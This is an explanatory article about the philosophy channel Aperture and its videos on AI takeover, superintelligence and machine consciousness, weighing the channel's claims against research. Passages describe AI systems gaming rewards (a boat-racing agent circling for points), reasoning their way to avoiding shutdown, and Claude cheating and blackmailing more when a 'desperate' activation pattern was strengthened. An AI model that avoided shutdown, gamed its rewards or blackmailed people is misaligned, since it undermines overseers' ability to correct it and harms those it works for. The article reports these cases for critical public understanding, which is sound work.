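# Aperture: a philosophy YouTube channel and its videos on AI

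## Who makes Aperture, whom it reaches and how it cites sources

Aperture is a YouTube channel and podcast of narrated essays on philosophy, psychology, science and the future. Mike McEwen founded it in 2017, and Underknown, a digital media company in Toronto, bought it in 2022. AI is a recurring subject, and the channel has covered a possible AI takeover, life with an AI companion, and the "dead internet" theory that bots and machine-written pages have taken over the web. Most of its episodes are about other subjects, such as addiction, social media habits, stoicism and the universe.

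### The format and some terms

A video essay is a scripted, narrated video that argues or explains over images, usually without interviews. YouTube's *Hour-long & Lovin' it* (2025) distinguishes video essays from classic explainers because essayists typically set out to prove a thesis. Videos related to the form received more than 200 million views in 2024, by YouTube's count.

*Underknown is building a network of curious content*, Gutelle's report for the trade site Tubefilter, described McEwen's essays for Aperture as balancing "a subdued, wondrous tone with abstract and colorful images". Underknown's show notes (the text a publisher posts with an episode) are less subdued. They use "you" for the listener, include many questions and end with a request to subscribe and share. The episodes from November 2025 to January 2026 on Underknown's *Aperture* page at Apple Podcasts run 15 to 35 minutes.

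The AI episodes rely on a few terms. Narrow AI is a system for one kind of task, such as playing the board game Go. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. *RA x ControlAI video*, another explainer for general viewers, describes AGI more concretely as AI that could do anything a person could do on a computer. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already handle many kinds of task, so they are not narrow AI.

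Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly every intellectual field. TIME's opinion piece *The AI Ban We Need* (2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires AI to outperform people at all cognitive tasks. The definition matters for any forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, because a system could meet the looser one well before the stricter one.

### From McEwen's channel to Underknown's

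According to Wikitubia's fan-written entry *Aperture*, McEwen opened the channel on 30 June 2017 and uploaded his first video, "The Most Advanced Civilization In The Universe", on 8 July. According to Gutelle, the video was still his most popular almost five years later.

Underknown (2022) announced on 10 March 2022 that it had bought Aperture, which was approaching 1.5 million YouTube subscribers. The companies did not disclose the price. Underknown already ran seven shows, including *What If*, a show about hypothetical scenarios, and *How to Survive*. It had developed all seven in-house, and Aperture was the first channel it bought. Chief executive Steve Hulford said the deal would extend the company's themes into philosophy, science and psychology, and that he hoped to grow the channel on Snapchat, Facebook and TikTok.

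In the same announcement, Underknown credited Aperture with "an unending optimism for the future of technology and humankind". But in November 2025 the company advertised an AI episode by warning that 2027 might bring the most dangerous milestone in human history. Both lines are marketing copy, so the contrast is weak evidence that the scripts changed. It does show that Underknown now sees alarm about AI as a way to attract listeners.

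The podcast began soon after the sale. The *Aperture* page in Pod Engine's podcast directory dates the first episode to 27 June 2022 and lists 82 episodes by 22 October 2026. That is between one and two a month, although the show's description advertises a new episode every Tuesday. Underknown also distributes Aperture through other feeds. Podstatus' *Aperture* (2026) page covers one with 48 episodes, the latest from 5 September 2026, and Rephonic's *Aperture* page covers another with 120. The figure of 82 therefore covers only one feed, not everything the channel has made.

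An essay's podcast date may differ from its video's release date. "The AI Takeover Is Closer Than You Think" appeared on the podcast on 25 November 2025, but the link blog thereflex.nl lists the YouTube version without a release date, so the video may be older. The gap would matter because the episode makes predictions about the next two years.

It is unclear who writes and narrates Aperture today. In 2022 Gutelle treated the essays as McEwen's own work, and Hulford said he looked forward to working with him. McEwen may still narrate the channel, but Underknown's *Aperture* page now names no writer, narrator or researcher, and Rephonic lists the host as unnamed. Underknown's *About Us* page describes a remote workforce spread over 52 countries.

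According to the same company profile, Underknown's staff "crunch the numbers" on past viewing to predict what audiences will enjoy next, which suggests that viewing figures influence its choice of subjects. If Aperture works this way too, a run of AI episodes may reflect good viewing figures for earlier ones more than a judgement that AI has become more important.

### Audience figures

| Measure | Figure | Date | Source |
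|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube subscribers | Approaching 1.5 million | 10 March 2022 | Underknown |
| YouTube views, all videos together | 211,811,345 | 15 September 2025 | Pod Engine |
| Podcast episodes, main feed | 82 | 22 October 2026 | Pod Engine |
| Spotify rating | 4.9 out of 5, from 1,504 ratings | October 2026 listing | Pod Engine |
| Apple Podcasts rating, US | 4.8 out of 5, from 67 ratings | October 2026 listing | Pod Engine |

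The subscriber figure is more than four years old, too old to indicate the channel's current size. A current figure would also be approximate, because YouTube publicly shows only abbreviated counts. Gardner et al. (2024), in *Analysis of over 1600 chemistry YouTube channels*, use subscriber numbers as a proxy for popularity and note that people can watch without subscribing.

Subscriber count can be a very poor proxy for how many views a video about AI gets. American Conservative University's *What You Would See During an AI Takeover* (2025) reposts the details of a video from Species, a channel that had 224,000 subscribers. The video had drawn about 2.4 million views in roughly six weeks, more than ten for every subscriber.

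Aperture's 212 million views are a better sign of scale, but they count plays rather than people, so someone who watches forty essays adds forty to the total. Pod Engine gives no breakdown by video, so the audience for any single AI essay is unknown. The total also dates from September 2025 and excludes later views.

Ratings are even weaker evidence. They come from people who liked or disliked a show enough to click a star, and Apple's US total rose only from 64 to 67 between two copies of the listing in early 2026. We can tell from a score of 4.8 from 67 people that a few committed listeners are happy, but not whether anyone understood, believed or acted on an argument.

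Underknown's company-wide follower count similarly overstates attention. The company claims more than 70 million followers, who watch about 400 million minutes a month across more than 100 channels. That is under six minutes per follower per month, less than half the length of Aperture's shortest recent episode.

Aperture may have been used in university teaching. One university course list includes a 2018 video, "Artificial Intelligence: Mankind's Last Invention", which runs 20 minutes and 21 seconds. The title and length match one of Aperture's videos, but the list does not name the channel.

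### Which AI videos draw viewers

Videos about AI catastrophe can reach large audiences on YouTube. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, runs a channel about AI risk called AI in Context. Its video "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence", about a scenario called AI 2027, has passed 10 million views. Another, on the "MechaHitler" persona that the chatbot Grok adopted in 2025, has passed 3 million. The first video has about a twentieth as many views as Aperture's whole catalogue had in September 2025.

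The videos' makers chose to report these successes, and people rarely publicize AI videos that few watched. The reasons for the success are also hard to separate. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* reports that 97.3% of the people who clicked like or dislike on the AI 2027 video chose like. The comments it quotes praise the production and the lighting, and viewers who liked those did not necessarily accept the video's forecast.

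Omeonga wa Kayembe (2025), in *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI*, analysed the metadata of 157 YouTube videos about AI, chiefly their titles and descriptions, and found fascination with what AI can do alongside anxiety over jobs, privacy and misinformation. Omeonga wa Kayembe reads this as evidence of public sentiment. But uploaders write the titles and descriptions, often to win clicks, so the study is better evidence of how channels present AI than of what their viewers think. Aperture's own promotion was similarly mixed, optimistic in 2022 and alarmed in 2025.

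### How much of Aperture is about AI

Nine recent episodes of the main podcast give a rough idea of its mix of topics, and one of them is about AI. Five of the nine ran between November 2025 and January 2026, on the AI takeover, people who do not post photos online, levels of consciousness, therapy language in everyday speech, and levels of thinking. An episode on Carl Jung and addiction followed in March 2026. The three latest that Pod Engine listed in October 2026 were on the writer Alan Watts, the fourth dimension and Spinoza's idea of God.

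The 120-episode feed looks similar. Rephonic identifies seven of the episodes by subject, and one, "24 Hours with My AI Companion", is about AI. The others range from the definition of art to protest in Iran. None of Rephonic's twenty topic labels for the feed refers to AI, and several refer to Saturn and its moons.

Across both groups, two of the sixteen episodes are about AI, or one in eight. Neither group is a random sample, and with so few episodes, one more on AI would change the share by several points. AI probably accounts for around a tenth of recent episodes, and it is clearly a minority topic.

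Underknown's descriptions of the show vary more than the episodes do. In early 2026, its Apple Podcasts description listed AI among the channel's questions, along with free will, nihilism and death. By the time of the Jung episode, Underknown's *Aperture* page there no longer mentioned AI. The description reproduced on Podstatus for the 48-episode feed still lists AI as one of four themes, along with the technological singularity, a supposed point after which people can no longer predict or control technological change.

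### Sources, sponsors and corrections

Underknown links to no sources in the show notes for the five episodes from November 2025 to January 2026. The notes for the AI takeover episode attribute its central warning to "AI experts from around the world" and "some of the smartest people alive", without naming any of them or citing a survey, paper or book. The one-sentence blurb on thereflex.nl for the YouTube version also credits unnamed experts. The only link on the podcast page leads to a paid subscription.

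The videos could name researchers in the narration or show citations on screen, so the missing links in the show notes do not prove that the writers skipped the reading. But viewers have to do the checking themselves, and the notes give them no starting point for finding out which experts expect a turning point by 2027 or how many others disagree.

The notes to the Jung episode contain an error that a link to the source would have exposed. Underknown quotes Jung's phrase *spiritus contra spiritum* and says "that letter" sparked the founding of Alcoholics Anonymous. But Jung used the phrase in a January 1961 letter to Bill Wilson, who had co-founded the organisation in 1935. Jung's earlier treatment of a patient did contribute to its origins, and the episode itself may tell the story correctly.

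Kurzgesagt, a German animation studio, works differently. Under its 17-minute film on superintelligence, *A.I* (2024), the studio links to a separate document of sources and further reading. It also names the narrator Steve Taylor, the musicians and the sponsor, the learning site Brilliant. The studio worked with a physics research group on another film, about asteroid defence, according to a UC Santa Barbara article. In *Kurzgesagt* (2022), a post on a Bowdoin College course blog, a student called the studio's methods some of the most transparent on YouTube and praised it for citing each claim.

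The comparison is slightly uneven because it sets Aperture's podcast notes against a YouTube description. Kurzgesagt also has over 20 million subscribers and presumably a large research budget. But size does not explain the whole difference, since Species, with 224,000 subscribers, also linked a document of detailed sources under its AI takeover video. A source list lets viewers look up claims they doubt, though it does not make a film accurate.

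Underknown earns money from Aperture by selling advertising on the channel, licensing the series to other outlets, and offering a paid podcast subscription, a Patreon membership and a merchandise shop. The notes to the AI takeover episode list no sponsor. On the show page, the company acknowledges that the Government of Canada made the project possible "in part", but does not specify a programme or an amount. The page has no corrections policy.

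## What the videos say about AI takeover and superintelligence

Aperture has made at least four episodes about advanced AI. "Artificial Intelligence: Mankind's Last Invention" came out as a video in 2018 and as a podcast in 2022. "AI is Getting Too Good" and "How AI is Saving Humanity" followed, and the podcast version of "The AI Takeover Is Closer Than You Think" came out on 25 November 2025. Full transcripts are scarce. Pod Engine has them for eight of the 82 episodes on the main feed and charges for access. Of the four episodes, the 2025 one has the most detailed public description.

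### Hope and alarm across the four episodes

The titles do not move steadily from hope to alarm. "Mankind's Last Invention" could mean that machines will do all our inventing afterward, or that humans will no longer exist to invent anything else. "Too Good" could be praise or a complaint. The third title is plainly hopeful and the fourth is plainly alarming. However, a title is poor evidence of what an essay concludes.

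Underknown's show notes for the 2025 episode are almost entirely alarming. The company warns of a milestone from which there is "no coming back", and offers hope only by asking whether merging with AI might save us. This is very different from the optimism it advertised when it bought the channel in 2022. But Underknown has promoted both hopeful and alarming views of AI since then, because it also advertised an episode in between about AI saving humanity.

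Since then, Aperture may have become more concerned with what AI does to its present users. Besides the episode about an AI companion, it has made "AI is Causing a Mass Psychosis", which the streaming service Anghami lists beside *How AI Is Saving Humanity*. The description of the psychosis episode starts with a TikToker who went viral in summer 2025 by accusing her psychiatrist of grooming her.

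### From AI art to the singularity

The 2025 episode runs 29 minutes, with chapters on AI art and text, the singularity, jobs, AlphaGo, switching AI off, the path from narrow AI to superintelligence, Neuralink and the 2027 warning. Underknown's notes cover the same topics as a series of claims and questions, with little reasoning to connect them.

AI that writes, paints and composes has a wider range of skills than a program that only plays Go, so it is reasonable evidence of progress towards general intelligence. It is weak evidence of a coming takeover, because a system can write a good sonnet without being able to design its own successor or carry out a long plan against its operators.

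Underknown also calls these abilities "just narrow AI" in its notes, although chatbots are not narrow in the usual sense. This mistake weakens Underknown's own case, because it makes general intelligence look like a single leap still ahead, when today's systems are already part of the way there.

The singularity chapter takes up a much older idea. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularised the term in a 1993 essay, which forecast the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he treats superhuman intelligence as the essence of the event, without which people would only get a glut of technical riches. The inventor Ray Kurzweil puts more weight on an exponential trend in technological progress, the "law of accelerating returns", and bases his forecasts on it. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expects AI to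 do everything a human can by 2029 and people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with it.

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function breaks down, often by going to infinity. An exponential curve has no such point, because a quantity that grows in proportion to itself (dx/dt = kx) stays finite at every date. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own square (dx/dt = kx²) does reach infinity at a definite date. A literal singularity would therefore need stronger feedback than Kurzweil's exponential, such as machines that get better at improving machines as they become smarter. Limits on chips, energy and the speed of experiments would presumably slow either kind of growth long before infinity.

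Underknown writes that AI is replacing jobs "faster than anyone predicted", which is a rash claim, since a single forecast of equally fast replacement would disprove it. Job losses are compatible with almost any view of superintelligence. An employer can replace an illustrator with software that will never be able to run a laboratory, and mass unemployment could happen without humans losing control of AI.

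The AI 2027 scenario, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, includes more of the missing steps. 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025) summarises them. AI agents arrive and people lose jobs, but AI systems also speed up AI research, governments and companies tighten security, and the AI systems turn out to have the wrong goals. People then choose whether to slow down or race ahead. Most of what happens in the scenario results from the faster research and the wrong goals, and the job losses are closer to a side effect.

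### What AlphaGo showed

According to Underknown's notes, AlphaGo defeated "the world's greatest player" at a game that people had spent 3,000 years mastering. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol of South Korea four games to one in March 2016. Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, a blog post from the week of the match, describes Lee more carefully as "one of the world's top players". Lee had won 18 international titles, but by 2016 Ke Jie of China led the unofficial world rankings. AlphaGo beat Ke three games to none in May 2017. Underknown's description fits Ke better than Lee, so it is a small error if the episode refers to Lee.

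The jump from Go to everything else is bigger. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and both players can see the whole board. A program can play millions of games against itself and learn from every result. The Scientific American post accordingly predicts that machines will replace people in any "well-defined task". Taking over a country, or even running a company, is not a well-defined task, and a program cannot practise it millions of times overnight.

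AlphaGo does support the narrower point that human skill at a task is a bad guide to how long people will stay ahead of machines. Many Go experts had expected a machine to need another decade to beat a top professional. But AlphaGo could only play Go, so its win could not show when a general system would arrive.

### Can people switch it off?

Underknown asks of AI: "Can we turn it off? Will we even want to?" The second question matters because people could lose control of AI even if every off switch still worked. A hospital or power grid that depended on an AI system might be unable to run without it, and a company that switched its own off would lose money if its rivals kept theirs running.

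The technical worry is that a system pursuing almost any goal will usually fail if somebody shuts it down first. A system capable enough to understand this has a reason to avoid shutdown, even if nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation. It would need a working model of its own situation and some means of acting on it, so the argument does not apply to AlphaGo. How far it applies to a given modern system depends on what the system learned to pursue in training, which developers cannot yet reliably determine.

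### Good's "last invention"

The idea that general intelligence would lead to superintelligence rests on an argument by the British statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, according to organism.earth's *Irving John Good*. In a 1965 paper, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

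The first inference is sound because it follows from the definition. The explosion also requires that each generation can improve on the last by a worthwhile amount, and that the machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as the improvements get harder to find. Good's argument also starts from a machine already far above human level. AGI, which only roughly matches people, does not meet his definition, although thousands of fast copies working together might have much the same effect.

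Good then wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition changes the meaning, because people could stop inventing and enjoy the results only if they could control the machine, a problem nobody has solved.

People who quote Good often drop his condition. MIRI, a research institute best known for warning about uncontrolled AI, ends the quotation just before it in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, and organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* does the same. Vinge kept the condition. According to a book extract in Gizmodo, writers usually leave out both the condition and the paper's opening sentence, in which Good said that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In autobiographical notes from 1998, Good suspected that "survival"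 in that sentence should be "extinction".

The title of Aperture's 2018 video uses Good's phrase without his condition. A short title has little room for the condition, so it would have to come in the narration. In the notes for the 2025 episode, Underknown does not mention Good but does raise the problem of control, by asking whether people could turn off a machine that had surpassed them.

### Merging with the machine

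Underknown asks whether merging with AI through technology like the brain implants from Elon Musk's company Neuralink would save us or make us lose "what makes us human". The question omits another possibility, that merging might not work well enough to do either.

Neuralink's implants have let paralysed people control a computer by thought. This is valuable, but it does not make them think faster. For a merger to protect people from superintelligence, the human part of the combined system would have to keep up with the machine part, or at least keep authority over it. Otherwise the person would be a slow component that the system could bypass. Kurzweil's forecast of a billionfold gain assumes that engineers will solve this problem. An implant also would not protect people from an AI system that somebody else builds and runs with no human part.

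### Do experts expect a point of no return by 2027?

The episode's main claim is that AI experts from around the world believe AI could pass a point of no return by 2027. In the notes, Underknown describes this as the point when AI stops being a tool and starts "improving itself beyond our control". That description combines self-improvement and loss of control, which could happen separately. AI could take over much of AI research while people still directed it, and people could lose control of a system that was not improving itself.

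The claim is too strong as a report of what experts in general thought in 2025. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Underknown could fairly have said that many experts fear a catastrophe, but most did not expect the decisive moment by 2027.

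Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent researchers to warn of extinction, predicted in Fortune that major risks could start to appear in five to ten years, and advised people to prepare in case they came sooner.

AI 2027 probably influenced the date a good deal. Kokotajlo wrote that the AI 2027 team's timelines had been "longer than 2027 when we published" and had since lengthened slightly, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* (January 2026). The article also reported that the team expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and had moved its horizon for superintelligence to 2034.

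The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. The milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland moved his date earlier by a similar amount. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the team moved its dates slightly earlier again and became somewhat more confident. An automated coder would still fall well short of superintelligence, so these dates put the point of no return later than 2028, if it comes at all.

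News coverage may partly explain why a scriptwriter might sincerely believe that the experts all agree. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites an earlier study of thirty years of American and British reporting, in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. Someone who follows the news will hear the same few people many times, and can easily mistake their views for those of the whole profession.

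### The evil robot army

One of Aperture's AI episodes opens with an "evil" AI that has a robot army. Most researchers who worry about AI takeover worry instead about a very capable system with the wrong goal. They think it could do enormous harm without hating anybody, just as builders can pour concrete over an anthill without having anything against ants.

A goal can go wrong because people specify it badly. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game. They wanted it to race, but they rewarded it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it scored well without ever finishing the race.

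Training can also produce the wrong goal when the reward is right. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded a program for reaching a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. It had learned to go right rather than to seek the coin. Both behaviors earned the same reward in training, so more of the same training would not have revealed the difference.

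Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, applies this to superintelligence in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He argues that rewarding a system when people approve of what it does doesn't produce a mind whose desire for nice things carries over to new situations. Yudkowsky is at the pessimistic end of the field, but he doesn't expect anything truly smart to attack with marching robots, since that would give people a chance to fight back. Critics doubt that the failures in small games tell us much about far more capable systems.

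*Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) says that an intelligence explosion could lead to utopia or extermination, and that the important thing is to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

The image of an evil machine affects what viewers look out for. Someone who expects one may feel reassured by a polite and helpful AI, but training on human approval would produce good manners whether or not the underlying goals were sound. An essayist may open with the popular image in order to correct it later, so we can't tell from the opening alone whether the essay will do so. The notes to the 2025 episode never call AI evil. They describe the danger as a tool slipping out of control, which is much closer to what the researchers say.

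### Is the alarm justified?

There is a decent case for dramatic presentation. If the risk is real, a calm tone can mislead too, because people take tone as a sign of how serious something is. Bengio argues that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and anyone who agrees has little reason to object to an essay for sounding worried. Drama can also help a video reach more people. 80,000 Hours' dramatic video about AI 2027 got more than 10 million views.

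Dramatic presentation can also come with careful content. The New York Times ran *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025) under the line "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", but the interview let Kokotajlo explain his reasons. Matt Jones gave a public lecture at Gresham College titled *AI Will Be Your Overlord* (2025) and told the audience that the question mark in its subtitle was deliberate, because there was room for hope as well as anxiety. *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of teaching notes on an Australian National University site, presents AI 2027 with a trigger warning and a defence of discussing it openly.

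The main problems with Underknown's version are the deadline and the claim of agreement. If 2027 passes without a catastrophe, some viewers will conclude that the whole worry was hype, including the parts that never depended on the date. "No coming back" may also leave people feeling that nothing can be done, which is discouraging for a student who won't graduate until 2028. The script of the *RA x ControlAI video* is just as blunt about extinction, but it tells viewers that extinction is avoidable and that people have to act to avoid it.

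Aperture became more alarmed about AI after 2022, as did the press. Ryazanov and colleagues studied 5,846 articles from 18 widely read news sites and found that coverage of AI rose tenfold in the six months after ChatGPT's launch, and that writers linked AI more closely with danger. They did not show that ChatGPT caused the change, and they did not look at YouTube.

Underknown could have been accurate and kept nearly all of the drama by saying "Some leading researchers fear that we could lose control of AI within a decade" and naming one of them in the notes.

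## What the videos say about consciousness, machine minds and simulation

"Every Level of Consciousness" came out on the podcast on 13 January 2026 and runs 31 minutes. In the show notes, Underknown writes that atoms do not feel and neurons are "just electrical signals firing in the dark", yet enough of them together produce someone who has opinions and falls in love. The company promises to take listeners from basic awareness up to self-reflection.

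The episode seems to share material with "Everything We Don't Know About Consciousness", a YouTube video of more than an hour. Their descriptions have several phrases in common, including "the sting of sadness". Video Highlight's *Everything We Don't Know About Consciousness* is a machine-made outline of the video, not a transcript. It misspells researchers' names, so it is a better guide to the video's topics than to its exact wording.

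The video has a 15-minute chapter on AI and consciousness. The podcast episode is half as long as the video, and Underknown does not mention AI in its notes, so podcast listeners may not get that chapter. Aperture may also discuss machine consciousness in other episodes, and "24 Hours with My AI Companion" is an obvious candidate.

### Are there levels of consciousness?

Doctors use "level of consciousness" in a fairly narrow sense. JoVE's *Understanding Consciousness*, a teaching resource, describes a range from deep sleep to high alertness. It separates awareness, which is noticing what happens inside and around you, from arousal, which is the body's readiness to act. Hospitals often use the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades a patient's eye, speech and movement responses.

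Self-reflection is not the top of that scale, since a half-asleep adult can brood about their life and a wide-awake baby can't think about its own. The video also covers colour-coded charts from Etsy and Reddit that arrange states of mind as stages to advance through. Some of these charts are about spiritual awakening, which hospital scales do not measure.

No established scientific scale runs from basic awareness to self-reflection, so Underknown's "levels" are mainly a way to organize a story. The company used the format again two weeks later in "The Highest Levels of Thinking", and asked listeners in the notes where they are on the hierarchy. The long video is arranged by topic rather than by level, with chapters on Descartes, the mind-body problem, personal identity, private experience and AI.

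### The hard problem

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the hard problem of consciousness in a 1995 paper, *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*. He contrasted it with "easy" problems, such as how the brain tells stimuli apart, directs attention and reports its own states. These may take a century to solve, but we know what a solution would look like, because solving each one means finding a mechanism that does a particular job. The hard problem is why experience accompanies these jobs at all. Nerve signals can explain why you pull your hand off a hot stove and shout, but they do not obviously explain why it hurts.

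According to Video Highlight, the video credits Chalmers and presents the problem as why mental processing comes with experience instead of being mere computation. That is a fair description. Underknown writes in the podcast notes that the problem has stumped philosophers "for centuries". The puzzle is that old, but Chalmers's name for it, the "hard problem", is more recent.

The YouTube description contains a worse mistake. Underknown writes that we have "measured every single neuron in our brains", but a human brain has about 86 billion neurons and nobody has measured them all. Researchers are still working on much smaller brains. According to the Digital Minds Newsletter by Will, Mitch and colleagues, the start-up Eon Systems announced in 2026 what it called the first embodied whole-brain emulation of a fruit fly, but critics dispute that claim. Underknown's mistake makes the hard problem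 look like the only one left, but most of the easy problems are also unsolved.

The video features the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, whose attention schema theory is an attempt to get around the hard problem. In his theory, the brain concentrates its resources on some signals at the expense of others, and it builds a simplified model of this process to control it, much as a phone shows a Wi-Fi icon instead of the details of the connection. The model leaves out the neurons, so when we consult it, we seem to find a ghostly inner awareness. Graziano thinks many mammals and possibly birds have some version of this self-model.

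Critics object that this explains why people say they have experiences, but not why they have them. Graziano replies that the seemingly non-physical extra ingredient is part of the brain's simplified picture, so there is nothing further to explain. The video later returns to why the brain's useful story about itself comes with sensations, but Video Highlight's outline doesn't show that the makers raised this question about Graziano's theory.

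The video's demonstrations are a weak guide to private experience. In one, people match the made-up names "kiki" and "bouba" to shapes, and in another they name the colours in an ambiguous picture. Most people match "kiki" to the spiky shape, so the first test is better known for showing agreement. People do disagree about ambiguous pictures, but they can report the disagreement and scientists can study it. The deeper worry is that your red might look like my green and nobody could report the difference, because we would both still call a tomato red.

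### Intelligence, human likeness and experience

In the description of its 2018 AI video, Aperture asks whether AI will "ever be just as human". An AI could be as clever as a person, behave like a person or have experiences as a person does, but none of these guarantees the others.

IBM's Watson, which beat two human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, may well have had intelligence without experience. Few people think it enjoyed winning. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Christof Koch*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch asks whether it feels like anything to be Watson, or to be Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*. Samantha is a harder case because she talks like a person, but that doesn't prove she has experiences.

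Aperture draws this distinction in the long video, using Chalmers's thought experiment of the philosophical zombie, a being that acts conscious but has no inner life. The comparison with chatbots is a little loose, because Chalmers's zombie is an atom-for-atom copy of a human and a chatbot is built very differently from a brain. Chalmers uses zombies to argue that physical facts alone do not explain experience, not that machines must lack it. He thinks a machine with the right organisation could be conscious.

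The video blurs this distinction when it discusses danger. It suggests that a self-aware AI with a drive for self-preservation might see humans as both resources and threats, but an AI does not need experiences to have a reason to avoid shutdown. The video also oversimplifies by presenting a choice between empathetic machines and emotionless ones that follow commands without conscience. Conscious beings can be cruel, and a system that feels nothing could still behave considerately.

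### Could a machine be conscious?

According to Video Highlight, the video's answer is that experts agree AI is not conscious yet, although rapid progress may soon change this. Many specialists do think roughly this about chatbots, but there is much less agreement than this suggests.

Functionalists think that any system with the right organisation is conscious, whatever it is made of. Global workspace theory is usually read as functionalist. On this theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once, and a computer could presumably do the same. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, calls this probably the leading scientific theory of consciousness. He notes that its main advocate, Stanislas Dehaene, and two collaborators argued in 2017 that a few fairly simple changes could make self-driving cars conscious.

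Other researchers think consciousness depends on biology. On this view, a simulated brain might not feel anything, just as a simulated storm does not make anything wet. Its defenders still have to say which feature of living tissue matters and why a machine could not have it. According to Will and colleagues, Christian de Weerd made a similar complaint in a report for the AI Cognition Initiative, calling the biological view underdeveloped as a research programme.

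A third group is agnostic. In a 2026 survey of consciousness tests, Chalmers argued that none of them can settle whether an AI is conscious, and that the evidence on both sides is weak. Aperture's video is closest to this group, since it presents consciousness as something we cannot yet define. But it covers functionalist ideas, through Graziano, more than the biological view, which Video Highlight's outline does not name.

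The video explains well why it is so hard to test a chatbot for consciousness. Chatbots learn from huge amounts of human writing about feelings, so a moving description of sadness is poor evidence that the chatbot is sad. The video proposes training a system without any facts about minds or neuroscience. If the system then started to wonder about its own inner life, we would have a better reason to take it seriously. Removing all such material would be very hard, because ordinary stories are full of it.

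Researchers can also look inside a system instead of relying on its answers. Anthropic's interpretability team found 171 patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions. The model cheated and blackmailed more often when the team strengthened the "desperate" pattern, and less often when they strengthened the "calm" one. These patterns affect behaviour much as emotions do, but the team does not claim that Claude feels emotions.

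The Digital Consciousness Model, from the AI Cognition Initiative, is a broader assessment that combines the evidence under a range of theories of consciousness, giving weight to each. Its developers found that the evidence was against the language models of 2024 being conscious, but not decisively, and that it was much stronger against simpler AI systems. The result depends on which theories they included and how much they trusted each one, and it covers models that are now two years old.

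### What people believe about AI minds

People saw minds in computers long before there was a serious case for doing so. In the 1960s, the chatbot ELIZA impressed its users by imitating a therapist with a few simple rules. For *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans studied millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals. They found that people's ideas of AI range from a passive tool to a humanlike "digital mind".

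In 2026 the biologist Richard Dawkins concluded that Claude was conscious after talking to it for three days. He argued that such systems now easily pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and that doubters keep changing the standard. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Dawkins had confused intelligence with consciousness. Aperture's philosophical zombies, which act like people but aren't conscious, illustrate the same distinction.

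These beliefs affect how people think we should treat AI. In a study by the Sentience Institute, seeing an AI as sentient increased people's moral concern for it more than seeing it as autonomous did. In its video, Aperture uses the example of Moxie, a companion robot for children, to ask whether losing one is like losing a living being. A child can grieve for Moxie whether or not the robot ever felt anything, so we can take the child's loss seriously without solving the hard problem of consciousness. Whether we owe anything to the robot itself may well depend on whether it can feel.

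The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who also features in the video, wants developers not to build synthetic consciousness until we understand the basic questions better. He argues from the claim that much of conscious life involves suffering. If engineers accidentally built a system that could suffer, they could copy it thousands of times before anyone noticed. Developers who don't know whether their machines would suffer have a good reason to wait before mass-producing them, even if optimists can reply that the machines might equally enjoy their lives.

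### The simulation argument

Underknown lists simulation theory among the podcast's topics, but none of the nine recent main-feed episodes is about it. Without a transcript of an older episode, we can't tell whether Aperture presents the philosopher Nick Bostrom's whole argument or only its most famous conclusion. Bostrom, in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2003), argues that at least one of these statements is true:

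- Humans are very likely to go extinct before reaching a "posthuman" stage, at which they would have enormous computing power.
- Posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own history.
- We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

The argument depends on what share of all people are simulated. Suppose a fraction f of civilisations like ours become posthuman, and each of those runs an average of N ancestor simulations. If every simulation contains about as many people as one real history, the simulated share is fN/(fN + 1). If one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman and each of those runs a million simulations, fN is 10,000 and 99.99% of people are simulated. If fN is only 0.01, the share is about 1%.

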